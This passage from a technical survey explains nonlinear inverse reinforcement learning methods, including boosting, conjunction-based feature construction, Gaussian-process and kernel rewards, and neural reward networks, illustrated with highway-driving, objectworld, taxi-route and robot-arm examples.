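Both methods did well on the robotics problems they were designed for. In one test, a person drew routes on overhead photographs, and the learner received only the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best linear cost map was almost uniform, so its planner chose straight lines. MMPBoost followed the human routes much better on a held-out region. The first feature it built was largely a road detector, computed from brightness at several scales. MMPBoost also outperformed the linear method when the linear method was given extra features that engineers had designed for this imagery.

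Ratliff and colleagues also used MMPBoost to learn obstacle avoidance for a large off-road vehicle, from 301 examples of an experienced operator driving by remote control. The base features included the slope of the ground and the density of laser returns at different heights. The learner started with the feature maps of a system that had been hand-tuned in the field for weeks, and added more by boosting. After a few rounds, its average loss was clearly lower than the hand-tuned system's. In one case, the hand-tuned system planned a route through dense woods to reach the goal, while the learned costs kept the vehicle on a narrow path, as the operator had done. However, the losses were averaged over the same 301 examples, so they are little evidence of performance on unfamiliar ground. For LEARCH, Ratliff and colleagues report hundreds of kilometres of autonomous travel through natural terrain.

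### Why distractor features defeat boosting

Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with boosting on a simulated highway where most of the component features are distractors. They used the outlaw driver, who speeds except near police, and a "lawful" driver, who speeds except in the right-hand lane. MMPBoost used decision trees of depth 5 and ran for eight rounds.

MMPBoost has no step that removes irrelevant features, so they also tried two versions that start with a single feature and can add the others only through MMPBoost's classifiers. MMPBoost (S) starts with the indicator for speed 1, the speed at which the failing methods wrongly drive. MMPBoost (L) starts with the indicator for the middle lane. Both ran for 16 rounds. The feature distance in the table measures how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from the demonstrator's.

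| Method | Lawful: actions mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: actions mispredicted | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 1.056 |
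| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 1.056 |

The misprediction rates understate the difference between the methods. FIRL correctly predicts only about four percentage points more of the lawful driver's actions than linear maximum margin planning, but its car maintains nearly the right speed, whereas the linear method's car slows to the speed of traffic after a short distance and stays at that speed. Boosting does not help with this.

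Average speed alone is no better a measure. MMPBoost (S) matches the lawful driver's average to three decimal places, yet at times it speeds in the right-hand lane. Its outlaw version often speeds near police cars, the one thing the outlaw driver avoids. Only the feature distance suggests a problem, as it is more than three times FIRL's for the lawful driver.

Levine and colleagues attribute the failure to MMPBoost's classifiers using only the states on two paths. If the patrol car in the demonstration happened to have a motorcycle next to it, "motorcycle near" would separate the two paths exactly as well as "police near", so the classifier could choose either. More distractors produce more such coincidences. FIRL's optimisation step covers the whole state space, so it accounts for a new feature's effects everywhere else on the road. Withholding most of the features at the start, as in the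 S and L versions, does not solve the problem, because the classifiers can reintroduce the distractors.

Levine and colleagues ran this comparison on a problem with a long list of mostly irrelevant features, the kind FIRL was built for. With the overhead photographs, the features were just one image at different resolutions. But the result held up when they later evaluated their Gaussian-process method, GPIRL. In those tests, MMPBoost and LEARCH both did consistently worse than FIRL and even than the plain linear maximum entropy method.

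### BNP-FIRL: a probability for every conjunction

FIRL uses a single tree in each round. BNP-FIRL (Bayesian nonparametric feature construction for IRL), by Choi and Kim, instead assigns a probability to every possible set of conjunctions and updates these probabilities using the demonstrations. "Nonparametric" here means the number of composite features is not fixed in advance.

BNP-FIRL takes its prior, the learner's beliefs before it sees any demonstrations, from the Indian buffet process. In this process, customers enter a restaurant one by one and choose from an unlimited number of dishes, favouring those that earlier customers took. Here the customers are component features and the dishes are composite features. The i-th component joins an existing composite with probability ζ/i, where ζ is the number of earlier components in it, and then starts an average of α/i new composites.

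With α = 1, for example, "fast" arrives first and starts one composite on average. "Police near" joins that composite with probability 1/2 and starts half a new one on average. If both are now in the same composite, "left lane" joins them with probability 2/3. New composites become rarer as more components arrive, so the expected total for M components, α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), grows slowly. With α = 1, it is about 5.4 for 128 components. The prior therefore favours a small number of features without ruling out a large one.

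On its own, this would make the conjunctions far too long. Each component joins α composites on average, so with α = 1 and 128 components, each of the 5.4 composites would have about 24 conditions and would hardly ever be true. Choi and Kim therefore give each component a switch that can turn it off in all composites at once, and they use a prior that can favour turning off most components. A component that takes part in a composite is equally likely to appear plain or negated.

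The likelihood, which measures how well a set of features and weights explains the demonstrations, is a softmax over actions:

P(a | s) = exp(η Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. η has the same role as the rationality parameter β. A mistake by the demonstrator lowers the probability of the demonstrations but does not make it zero.

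Suppose the speeding driver makes 20 separate choices, ten on the empty road and ten near police, and speeds seven times on the empty road and once near police. This record is about 58 times as probable under a reward with the correct weights on "fast" and the conjunction as under the best reward that uses "fast" alone. With 40 choices in the same proportions, the factor would be more than 3,000. The learner adopts the conjunction once this factor outweighs the higher prior probability of rewards with fewer and simpler features.

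The program cannot compute the updated probabilities for 10⁶¹ conjunctions, so it draws samples from them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that makes a long series of small random changes and tends to keep those that make the current hypothesis more probable. Each pass goes through the following changes:

- It turns each component's switch on or off, with odds that depend on the likelihood in each case and on how many other switches are on.
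- It decides whether each component appears plain or negated in each composite. The prior is neutral here, so only the likelihood counts.
- It adds components to existing composites or removes them, favouring composites that many other components have joined.
- It proposes brand-new composites, each starting from a single component, and accepts them with a probability that depends on how much they improve the likelihood.
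- It moves each weight by a small random amount and accepts or rejects the change in a similar way.

Any change to the reward also changes Q*, so the program has to plan again to evaluate the change. With 128 components and four composites, one pass involves up to about 1,300 changes, although changes to switched-off components don't affect the reward and need no planning.

Choi and Kim average the reward over the samples to get the learned reward. They cannot average the features, because different samples contain different numbers of them, so they show the features from the most probable sample.

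### Four formulas instead of twenty-one

On the single-colour version of objectworld, BNP-FIRL learned four features from 20-step demonstrations:

| Learned feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| colour 1 within 3 AND colour 2 within 2 | 8.61 |
| colour 1 within 3 AND NOT colour 2 within 2 | −11.53 |
| colour 1 within 3 AND NOT colour 2 within 2 AND colour 3 within 9 | −7.29 |
| NOT colour 3 within 9 | 0.51 |

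The top two formulas are exactly the conditions under which the true reward is 1 and −2, with the right thresholds out of the 32 available for each colour. The other two contain colour 3, a distractor. The penalty should be twice the size of the bonus everywhere, but it is about 1.3 times the size far from colour 3 and about 2.2 times near it. The order of the three reward levels is still right in every part of the grid. Readers can also see the mistake in the list of formulas, which would be much harder with a kernel or a neural network.

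FIRL produced 21 features on the same problem, and its expected value difference was higher. Choi and Kim attribute this mainly to the tree, which assigns each state to exactly one feature, whereas BNP-FIRL's features can overlap. Suppose the speeding driver also likes the left lane. Three overlapping features can express these preferences: "fast", "fast AND police near" and "left lane". A tree needs six leaves, because it has to separate three cases (slow, fast with no police near, and fast with police near) both in the left lane and outside it. Every further independent yes-or-no preference adds one overlapping feature but doubles the number of leaves, so each leaf has fewer demonstrated states from which to learn its reward.

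With optimal demonstrations, BNP-FIRL did about as well as GPIRL. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, BNP-FIRL outperformed both GPIRL and FIRL. Choi and Kim suspect that the softmax likelihood is particularly robust to this kind of noise, but they did not test that explanation separately.

FIRL has difficulty with noise because its constraints require every demonstrated action to be the best one available. If the driver once speeds past a patrol car by mistake, the quadratic program has to find a reward that makes speeding the best action there, and the tree may then split on an irrelevant component that distinguishes that spot, such as a nearby motorcycle. Levine and colleagues, who developed FIRL, thought suboptimal examples were the likely reason it did worse than GPIRL on objectworld when the demonstrations came from a noisy simulated expert. Human drivers are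 not optimal either, but FIRL was still among the three best methods that Levine and colleagues tried on the simulated highway with human demonstrations.

Choi and Kim's own highway test used 31 component features and optimal demonstrations of 200 steps, and changes of lane or speed failed 30% of the time. BNP-FIRL again did better than FIRL, though slightly worse than GPIRL. The rewards that BNP-FIRL and GPIRL learned looked very similar to the true one, while FIRL's looked very different. FIRL did much better in the earlier highway comparison, so how well it recovers a missing combination evidently depends a good deal on the details of the test.

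### San Francisco taxis

Choi and Kim also applied BNP-FIRL to GPS traces of 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, covering 1,137 miles on a map of 20,531 road segments. The component features were road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the road was one-way, and turn angle. Each trip had its own destination, but the program learned a single set of features and weights for all trips. The scores below come from trips held out of the training data. Turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of distance on the correct roads.

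| Method | Turns | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian IRL, component features only | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| BNP-FIRL | 86.28% | 48.70% |

BNP-FIRL predicts 5.9 percentage points more of the route than maximum entropy IRL does, but its composite features account for at most 1.8 of those points. The Bayesian method in the fourth row gains the other 4.1 using the same softmax likelihood as BNP-FIRL and only the original components. The scores of these two methods have standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7. The evidence that composite features help predict turns is a little stronger, with a gain of 1.3 points and standard errors of 0.6 and 0.2.

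The learned formulas suggest why the gain is small. Six of the nine involve only one component, such as a hard left turn, which has the largest penalty at −2.40, or a speed limit above 40 mph, at −1.38. So a weighted sum of the original features was already most of the way there. The most interesting exception has a weight of −1.98 and joins five conditions:

highway AND NOT secondary street AND NOT below 20 mph AND NOT soft right turn AND NOT straight

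The formula penalises turning on a highway unless the turn is a soft right, which is how a driver takes an exit ramp. Separate weights on "highway" and "soft right turn" could not express this. The formula is also more complicated than necessary, because a highway is never a secondary street.

The drivers avoided highways and fast roads more than ordinary streets, which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, averaging 2.27 miles. If so, the learned reward partly reflects the trips in the data and might not carry over to longer ones. The drivers' true reward is unknown, so the test can only measure prediction. It also does not show how other feature-building methods would have done, since Choi and Kim did not run FIRL or GPIRL on the taxi data, where adapting them to many destinations was not straightforward.

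### When the components are wrong or missing

FIRL and BNP-FIRL both need discrete components, so Levine and colleagues had to leave FIRL out of their tests with continuous features. Before either algorithm can use a distance, someone has to convert it into yes-or-no thresholds, and the choice of thresholds limits what the algorithm can find. If objectworld supplied a threshold only every five cells, no conjunction could express "within 3 cells of colour 1". Supplying every threshold avoids this problem but produces the long list of mostly irrelevant components. Boosting with regression trees can set its own cut-off points, as it did with the brightness values in the photographs.

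If "police near" is not on the list of components, FIRL's optimisation step still infers different rewards for different stretches of road, and the tree then splits on whichever listed components happen to coincide with the patrol cars. Levine and colleagues say that FIRL's features can transfer to any new environment where the components are well defined, but a feature built on such a coincidence can fail there.

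Even when every component feature is supplied, conjunctions are a clumsy way to express some preferences. Suppose the driver minds being less than two seconds behind a patrol car. The time gap is just one supplied feature, distance, divided by another, speed, but no single conjunction can express this preference. The learner needs a separate one for each speed, such as closer than 2 units at speed 1 and closer than 4 at speed 2. If her discomfort also increases gradually as the gap shrinks, each of those conjunctions splits into several more, and the algorithm has to learn each one from the few demonstrated states that satisfy it.

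## Kernel and Gaussian-process rewards

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two states are from their feature values. A learner that uses a kernel assumes that similar states have similar rewards, so it can interpolate between states whose rewards it has estimated. This lets it represent a gradual preference, such as the driver's growing discomfort as she approaches a patrol car, without a list of conjunctions.

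### Similarities as features

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2)

It equals 1 when two states have the same feature values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart. The reward of a state x is then a weighted sum of its similarities to some reference states x₁, …, xₙ:

r(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

This is still a linear reward, except that each feature is now the similarity to one reference state. That is enough to express what the speeding driver wants. Take the four situations on her road as reference states, each described only by "fast" and "police near". Situations that differ in one feature have a similarity of 0.61, and situations that differ in both have a similarity of 0.37. Solving four equations for the four weights gives:

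| Reference state | True reward | Weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, empty road | 0 | −3.36 |
| Slow, police near | 0 | 3.96 |
| Fast, empty road | 1 | 5.54 |
| Fast, police near | −2 | −6.52 |

Speeding on an empty road contributes 5.54 to its own reward. The other three situations contribute −3.96 (fast, police near), −2.04 (slow, empty road) and 1.46 (slow, police near), which gives the correct total of 1.00. The other three rewards are also exactly right, although nobody supplied the conjunction as a feature. However, the weights are hard to interpret. For example, driving slowly near police has a weight of 3.96, although the driver is indifferent to it.

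### Predicting a reward from two known points

A Gaussian process turns a kernel into a probability distribution over reward functions. Before any data arrive, it treats the rewards of any set of states as normally distributed with mean zero, and the kernel sets the covariance between each pair. Once the rewards at some points are known, the most likely reward anywhere else is

r(x) = kₓᵀ K⁻¹ u

Here u lists the known rewards, K holds the similarities between the known points, and kₓ holds the similarities between x and each known point.

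Suppose there is one feature, x, and the reward is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The similarity between these two points is exp(−2), or 0.135, and the entries of K⁻¹u are −0.138 and 1.019. At x = 1, the similarity to both points is 0.607, so the predicted reward is 0.607 × (1.019 − 0.138) = 0.53.

| x | Similarity to x = 0 | Similarity to x = 2 | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
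| 0 | 1 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At x = 5, the prediction has almost returned to the prior mean of zero. The standard deviation of 1.00 shows that the two known points provide almost no information about the reward there, and nothing in the data suggests that it is low. Predicting zero for unfamiliar states can distort planning. If most of the inferred rewards are negative, a planner will favor an unfamiliar state because its predicted reward is higher.

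### GPIRL

An ordinary Gaussian process needs examples of inputs and outputs, but in IRL nobody observes the rewards. GPIRL (Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning), the method of Levine and colleagues, treats the rewards at a limited set of points as unknowns and searches for the values that best explain the demonstrated actions. The points are called inducing points. The program works as follows:

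1. It takes as inducing points the feature values of every state in the demonstrations, and adds some random states.
2. It starts with a guess for the rewards u at these points and for the settings θ of the kernel.
3. It computes the reward of every state from u, using the formula above.
4. It plans under that reward with the maximum entropy model, which gives each action the probability P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′).
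5. It scores the result, adjusts u and θ in the direction that improves the score, and returns to step 3.

The score has two parts, the IRL log likelihood and the Gaussian process's log marginal likelihood:

log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ)

The IRL part measures how probable the demonstrations D are under the reward r. By itself, it would allow any reward that made the demonstrated actions likely, however erratic. The other part expands to

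log P(u, θ) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ)

where n is the number of inducing points. The first term makes abrupt changes expensive. In the one-dimensional example, a rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2 costs 0.51, while the same rise over a distance of 0.5 costs 2.26. The second term, with the determinant of K, favours kernels that treat many states as similar and so lead to simpler rewards.

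The rewards between inducing points remain uncertain, so strictly the program should average over all their possible values. It has no formula for that average, so Levine and colleagues set the uncertainty to zero and use the predicted reward alone. They note that the program would also use this reward in a new environment. They suggest that later methods could use the uncertainty, for example to avoid states whose reward is in doubt or to show the expert where more demonstrations would help. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, a 2025 review, describes the aim of Bayesian IRL as estimating the full distribution over rewards. GPIRL finds only the single most probable answer.

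Computing time depends largely on the number of inducing points. At each round the program inverts K, which takes time proportional to the cube of that number. A 32-by-32 objectworld has 1,024 cells, but sixteen demonstrations of eight steps visit at most 128 of them. Using 128 inducing points instead of 1,024 makes the inversion about 512 times faster. In principle, two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions, though nobody knows in advance where to place them. The planning in step 4 still covers every state, however many inducing points are used.

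### Learning which features matter

With the plain Gaussian kernel, a motorcycle in the next lane makes two situations as different as a patrol car does. GPIRL therefore gives each feature j its own relevance weight Λⱼ:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σⱼ Λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

The factor β sets the overall scale of the rewards. If "motorcycle near" has a relevance weight of zero, two situations that differ only in whether a motorcycle is near must have the same reward. If "police near" has a weight of 4, the similarity between speeding with and without police nearby falls to exp(−2), or 0.14, and the two rewards can differ widely.

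This makes the search much smaller than a search over conjunctions. The 128 distance features of a two-colour objectworld allow about 10⁶¹ conjunctions but have only 128 relevance weights. The drawback is that each weight applies in every state. The driver cares about police only when she is speeding, but the kernel can't make "police near" relevant at high speed and irrelevant at low speed. The model has to learn from examples that police don't affect the reward at low speed, whereas the formula fast − 3·(fast AND police near) already implies this.

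### Two ways the kernel can collapse

If the relevance weights make two inducing points identical, K has a determinant of zero and −½ log|K| becomes infinite. In ordinary regression, the observed outputs prevent this, because a kernel that ignores every feature fits them badly. GPIRL has no observed outputs, so it can move all the learned rewards to zero, which makes the first term zero, and increase the score without limit by reducing every relevance weight to zero.

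Levine and colleagues block this in two ways. They assume that the positions of the inducing points are slightly uncertain, which adds a small constant to the squared difference between any two points in each feature. As long as at least one feature has some relevance, no two points can then be identical. But the score could still grow without limit as all the relevance weights shrink towards zero together, or as β does, so they also add a penalty:

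−½ tr(K⁻²)

The penalty becomes very large when one inducing point's reward almost determines another's. For two points with a similarity of 0.99 and β = 1, the determinant term raises the objective by about 2, while the penalty lowers it by about 5,000.

A further penalty, Σ log(Λⱼ + 1), favours a few large relevance weights over many moderate ones. The penalty is 2.4 for one feature with a weight of 10, but 6.9 for ten features with a weight of 1 each.

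### Bending the scale around a threshold

The Gaussian kernel favours rewards that change smoothly, but the reward in objectworld jumps. A cell 3 steps from colour 1 can be worth something quite different from a cell 4 steps away, while cells 4 and 10 steps away are equivalent. To represent this, the warped kernel first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ))

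and then compares the results. The curve is steep around m and nearly flat elsewhere, and ℓ sets how wide the steep part is.

With m = 3.5 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 3, 4 and 10 become 0.08, 0.92 and 1.00. If the relevance weight is 10, the similarity between distances 3 and 4 is only 0.03, while the similarity between 4 and 10 is 0.97. The reward can therefore change sharply at the threshold and hardly at all beyond it.

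GPIRL learns m and ℓ for each feature together with everything else, which makes the search less reliable. Once ℓ is small, moving m slightly has almost no effect on the score, so a threshold in the wrong place tends to stay there. Levine and colleagues had to restart the search from several random settings to find good solutions consistently.

### Objectworld and the highway

In objectworld with two colours, GPIRL needed at least 16 demonstrations to learn rewards that produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, both in the training environment and in the transfer tests. It performed equally well when Levine and colleagues raised the number of colours to 12, which increased the number of yes-or-no features from 128 to 768. Maximum entropy IRL and FIRL improved with more demonstrations but never matched GPIRL. A version of maximum entropy IRL that favoured few non-zero weights did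 better than the standard version, but it was still linear. FIRL, which works poorly with noisy demonstrators, learned an overly complicated reward.

The linear methods did even worse with continuous distances than with yes-or-no features, because a single weight on "distance to colour 1" cannot produce a threshold. GPIRL, now with the warped kernel, performed about as well as before.

When Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a simulated highway with yes-or-no features, it was only modestly better than the other methods in the training environment but much better in new traffic. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the training road without capturing the link between speed and police. GPIRL defines rewards over feature values rather than places on the road, so it can compute rewards in a new environment from the similarities between the new states and the old inducing points.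 This only helps if the relevance weights are right, and the transfer scores suggest they were. With continuous features, the linear methods struggled even in the training environment.

Levine and colleagues generated the synthetic demonstrations from the same model of human error that GPIRL assumes, which gave it an advantage over FIRL. The demonstrations from people driving in the simulator are therefore a useful check. With these, GPIRL again came closest to the intended behaviour, its scores were similar to those with the synthetic demonstrations, and its reward map clearly penalised speeding near police.

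Both environments suited the method. They were designed to be hard for linear rewards, and each relevant distance has exactly one threshold, which is the shape the warped kernel can represent most easily. The reward for a driver who disliked being either too close to the car ahead or too far behind it would need two thresholds on the same feature.

### Continuous control, and a test where the linear method wins

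GPIRL plans over every state at each round, which is impossible for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid this by looking only at the neighbourhood of each demonstration. They approximate the total reward near the demonstrated actions by a quadratic function, which gives an approximate log likelihood of

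½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

Here g is the slope of the total reward as the actions change, H is its curvature, and d is the number of action values. The likelihood is high when the demonstration lies at the top of a steep peak in the reward. Suppose the reward for a single steering angle falls off as −(c/2)(angle − ideal)². The best-fitting c is 4 if the demonstrations typically miss the ideal by 0.5 and 100 if they typically miss by 0.1, so more precise demonstrations lead to a learned reward that penalizes errors more heavily.

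This also means the person doesn't have to do everything well. If a driver takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route, the method can still learn from the turns. But it learns nothing from the choice of route, even when the route is good.

Levine and Koltun combined this likelihood with either a linear reward or a Gaussian process, so they could test directly when the kernel helps. In a simulated task with a two-jointed arm, the true reward had a peak in the middle of the workspace and four pits around it. A weighted sum of 25 bump-shaped features, arranged in a grid over the workspace, could represent this reward well. When the only features were the coordinates of the arm's tip, no weighted sum could represent it, and only the Gaussian process learned the reward. In a simpler navigation task with the same kind of grid, the kernel was unnecessary. Both versions found the right behaviour,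 but the linear one needed fewer demonstrations.

They also learned from people driving a simulated car with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes, using sixteen 13-second examples of three driving styles. Since the drivers' true rewards were unknown, they compared the learned behaviour with held-out demonstrations. The times below show how long the car spent within two car-lengths of another car.

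| Style | | Average speed | Time close behind | Time close in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| | human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| | human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

The three styles are easy to tell apart in the learned behaviour, but it matches the human driving unevenly. The learned tailgater drives 18 km/h more slowly than the human one and never gets in front of another car. The supplied features included bumps in front of, behind and beside the other cars, so they already covered much of what distinguishes the styles.

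### Deep Gaussian processes

A kernel fails when states with similar features have very different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with binary world, a test taken from work on neural-network rewards. Every cell of a grid is red or blue, and a cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 block around it. The reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

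Changing one red cell to blue can thus turn a reward of 1 into −1, although the two patterns have a similarity of 0.61 under the plain kernel. Two patterns that each have four blue cells, none in the same place, differ in eight cells and have a similarity of only 0.02, yet their rewards are equal. Relevance weights cannot help, because all nine cells matter equally. Conjunctions would work but would be very inefficient, because there are 126 patterns with four blue cells and another 126 with five. The learner needs one new feature, the number of blue cells.

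Jin and colleagues add a layer that can learn such a feature. One set of Gaussian processes maps the supplied features to a few hidden features, and another Gaussian process maps the hidden features to the reward. If a hidden feature comes to represent the number of blue cells, patterns with four and five blue cells lie apart, and a Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel can assign them different rewards. The program learns both layers together from the demonstrations. The exact probability of the demonstrations is too hard to compute with two layers, so the program maximises a lower bound on it. Inducing points in both layers reduce the computation.

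In binary world, GPIRL and the deep version both did well in the training environment, but the deep version did significantly better in the transfer test. GPIRL had evidently found a reward that fitted the demonstrated cells without finding the rule that determined the rewards. When Jin and colleagues plotted the deep version's hidden features, states with equal rewards formed clusters, whereas they were thoroughly mixed in the original features.

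The deep version also scored better than GPIRL in objectworld, both in training and in transfer, and its lead grew with more demonstrations. On the highway, it came closest to the optimal behaviour and was least likely to speed near police. GPIRL had already done well in both environments, so the binary world results are the strongest evidence for the extra layer.

### Preferences between actions, and rewards mixed with values

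Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, start from the same kind of reward but read the demonstrations differently. At each observed state, they draw a preference graph, with an arrow from every action the demonstrator chose to every action she did not. The probability of an arrow from action a to action b is

Φ((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise. If a is better than b by exactly σ, the arrow has a probability of 0.76. If the demonstrator chose two different actions in the same state, the graph treats them as equally good, and the likelihood falls as the gap between their Q-values grows. With the kernel held fixed, finding the most probable reward is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

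In a grid navigation task, an apprentice using this reward reached the teacher's goal more often than one using Ng and Russell's linear method, especially when there were few demonstrations. In another test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to escape a valley. The learner saw the right actions in half of the car's possible states, for example 60 out of 120, and filled in the rest well enough to escape about as quickly as a planner with the true reward. The supplied features were position and velocity, which fully describe the car's state. The test therefore shows that a kernel can fill gaps between observed states, but it provides little evidence about missing combinations of features.

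Planning at every round remains the main expense for large problems. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, remove it by placing the Gaussian process on a different quantity:

f(s) = r(s) + γV*(s)

The function f gives the reward of a state plus the discounted value of continuing optimally from it. Given f, the program gets the value of an action by averaging f over the states it may lead to, and then recovers the reward by subtraction, so it never has to solve the planning problem. However, the kernel now assumes that states with similar features have similar values as well as similar rewards, and a state's value depends on what lies around it. Two cells equally far from colour 1 can have very different values if only one is next to a good region. Li and Burdick tested the method on objectworld grids of only 5 by 5 cells,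 measuring how well the learned reward correlated with the true one, so their accuracy results do not show whether this added assumption matters for transfer.

### Kernel rewards for whole populations

Recent work uses kernel rewards in mean-field games, which model very large populations where each person responds to the behaviour of the crowd as a whole. Traffic is the standard example, since a driver's best route depends on how many others take it. In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) look for the reward in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of all functions that weighted sums of kernel similarities can produce or approximate arbitrarily well. Their kernel takes the person's state, the person's action and the distribution of the population as inputs.

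The learning rule uses the same difference of feature counts as maximum entropy IRL, except that the feature vector may be infinitely long. Anahtarci and colleagues prove that this difference shrinks to zero if the steps are small enough, and that the resulting behaviour solves the original problem. GPIRL has no such guarantee because it also learns the kernel. But Anahtarci and colleagues keep the kernel fixed, so their method has no relevance weights to switch off distractor features.

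They tested the kernel method on a traffic game in which drivers' preferences reverse depending on the state, much as the speeding driver's do when a patrol car appears. It reproduced the drivers' behaviour with less than a tenth of the error of a linear reward with about as many parameters. As in objectworld, the linear reward could not express the drivers' preferences. The theory assumes that the learner knows the population's long-run statistics exactly, so it doesn't establish how many demonstrations the method would need.

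In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) extend this to people who care about their long-run average reward and do not discount the future. Without a discount factor, the usual argument that planning converges no longer holds. They restore it by assuming that some set of states can be reached from every state with at least a fixed probability, whatever actions people take. In a simulated consumer-choice model, behaviour under the learned kernel reward closely matched the demonstrations.

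*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the reward depend on the distance between a state's features and a learned parameter vector, whereas GPIRL compares each state with many inducing points. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to learn a limit that the demonstrator will not cross, rather than a reward. It collects the points where a demonstration reaches the limit, along with estimates of the direction in which the limit lies. A hard limit may describe some preferences better than a penalty.

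### Two states with the same features

None of these kernels can make up for a feature that was not supplied. Two states with the same supplied feature values have the same similarity to every inducing point, so they get the same predicted reward, whatever the relevance weights and thresholds. This is also true of the deep version, because its hidden features are functions of the supplied ones.

If the feature list contains only "fast" and the current lane, and police are nearby half the time in every lane, a kernel learner learns roughly the same reward for speeding as the linear learner and never speeds. If the patrol cars in the demonstrations mostly kept to the right-hand lane, the kernel learner can give that lane a high relevance weight and rely on the coincidence between lane and police.

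A designer could instead give the kernel the raw state, from which the missing feature can be computed, but similarity between raw states is often a poor guide to similarity in reward. For example, the inputs might include the positions of a robot's hand and a laptop along a table, each with a relevance weight of 1. Sliding both one unit to the right leaves the distance between them unchanged, but the new state's similarity to the original falls to 0.37. Moving only the hand changes the distance, but the similarity falls only to 0.61, so the kernel treats the harmless change as the larger one.

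Relevance weights cannot correct this, because they stretch each coordinate separately and the preference depends on the difference between two coordinates. The learner has to relearn the same preference for each position of the laptop, and every further coordinate multiplies the number of combinations to cover. Three values for each of the 36 numbers in the robot-arm experiments of Bobu and colleagues would give about 10¹⁷ combinations. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their nonlinear method still depends on supplied features to predict rewards in unfamiliar regions. A deep Gaussian process could in principle learn the distance from hand to laptop as a hidden feature, but Jin and colleagues tested theirs only in environments where the supplied features already determine the reward.

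## Neural rewards that learn their own features

The kernel learner had to relearn the laptop preference for each position of the laptop because it could not subtract one coordinate from another. A neural network can do the subtraction itself. A typical hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If h and l are the positions of the hand and the laptop along a table, two such units give the distance between them, wherever the laptop stands:

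|h − l| = max(0, h − l) + max(0, l − h)

A reward network consists of one or more layers of hidden units with a weighted sum on top:

r(s) = w·φ_θ(s)

Here φ_θ(s) lists the outputs of the last hidden layer, and θ stands for all the weights below it. This is still a linear reward, but the program now learns the features φ as well as their weights w. For the speeding driver, one hidden unit can replace the missing conjunction:

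r = fast − 3·max(0, fast + police near − 1)

Binary world, where the reward is 1 for four blue cells in a block of nine and −1 for five, needs only four hidden units. If n is the number of blue cells, then

r = max(0, n − 3) − 3·max(0, n − 4) + 3·max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

The same reward takes 252 conjunctions.

### Passing the error back through the layers

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks with the maximum entropy model. Their program repeats four steps:

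1. The network computes the reward of every state.
2. The program plans under that reward and computes the expected number of visits to each state, just as the linear method does.
3. It subtracts the expected visits from the demonstrated ones.
4. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the inputs, converts these differences into a change for every weight in the network.

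In symbols, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

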